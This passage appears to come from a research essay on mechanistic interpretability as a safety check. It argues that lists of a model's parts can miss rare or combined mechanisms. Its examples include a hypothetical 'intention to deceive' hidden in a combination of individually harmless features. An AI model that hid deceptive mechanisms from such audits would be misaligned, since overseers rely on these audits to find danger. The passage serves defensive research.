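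Current lists of parts are far from providing this assurance. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles have unknown functions, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. A description based on ordinary text could also miss what a neuron does in situations the text doesn't include.

Good average performance doesn't rule out a rare mechanism either. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out everything their weight pieces didn't cover, the model's prediction error rose by about 0.01. Suppose the omitted part contained a mechanism that mattered for only one word in a million, and losing it raised the error on that word by 10. The average error would rise by 0.00001, a thousandth of the increase they observed.

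This argument refutes the idea that any convenient level will do for every purpose. It supports a lowest level less well, because a list of parts can be complete without being atomic, as with the nine coloured shapes. The neurons of an MLP layer are in one sense a complete list of its parts, since their contributions add up exactly to the layer's output. The list also doesn't have to be unique, because two complete lists could both reveal the same danger.

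A safety team needs parts fine enough to separate what is dangerous from what is harmless. A part labelled "chemistry" could cover both school experiments and nerve agents, so the team would have to divide it. The team would have no reason to divide "school experiments" further. How finely a network must be divided depends on the danger, and may vary from one part of the network to another.

A researcher with a complete list could also miss a danger that arises only from a combination of parts. Suppose a network represents an intention to deceive by the direction (0.71, 0.71), and the list contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a harmless description. The list is complete, but the researcher would have to examine the two parts together to find the intention. The 9,972 live pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues analysed form about 50 million pairs, and many more groups of three.

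Natural parts would help if a dangerous function corresponded to one of them, because checking a list is much easier than checking every combination. But listing only the smallest parts might make the function harder to find. If "deceive the user" consists of simpler features for a person, a belief and a falsehood, the list would contain only those features, all of which an honest model also needs. A safety team would do better with a larger unit that combines them, provided it could also show that it hadn't missed other such units.

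Rabiza discusses a stricter standard, on which a mechanistic explanation must specify every causally relevant part at every relevant level. Explanations of neural networks usually fail this standard because they leave out the hardware, and Rabiza accepts them as sketches. Leaving out the hardware is reasonable for most safety questions, since the same weights should behave in nearly the same way on different chips. But the explanation has to include the hardware if the question is whether someone has tampered with the chips, so even people who demand completeness have to say what the explanation is for.
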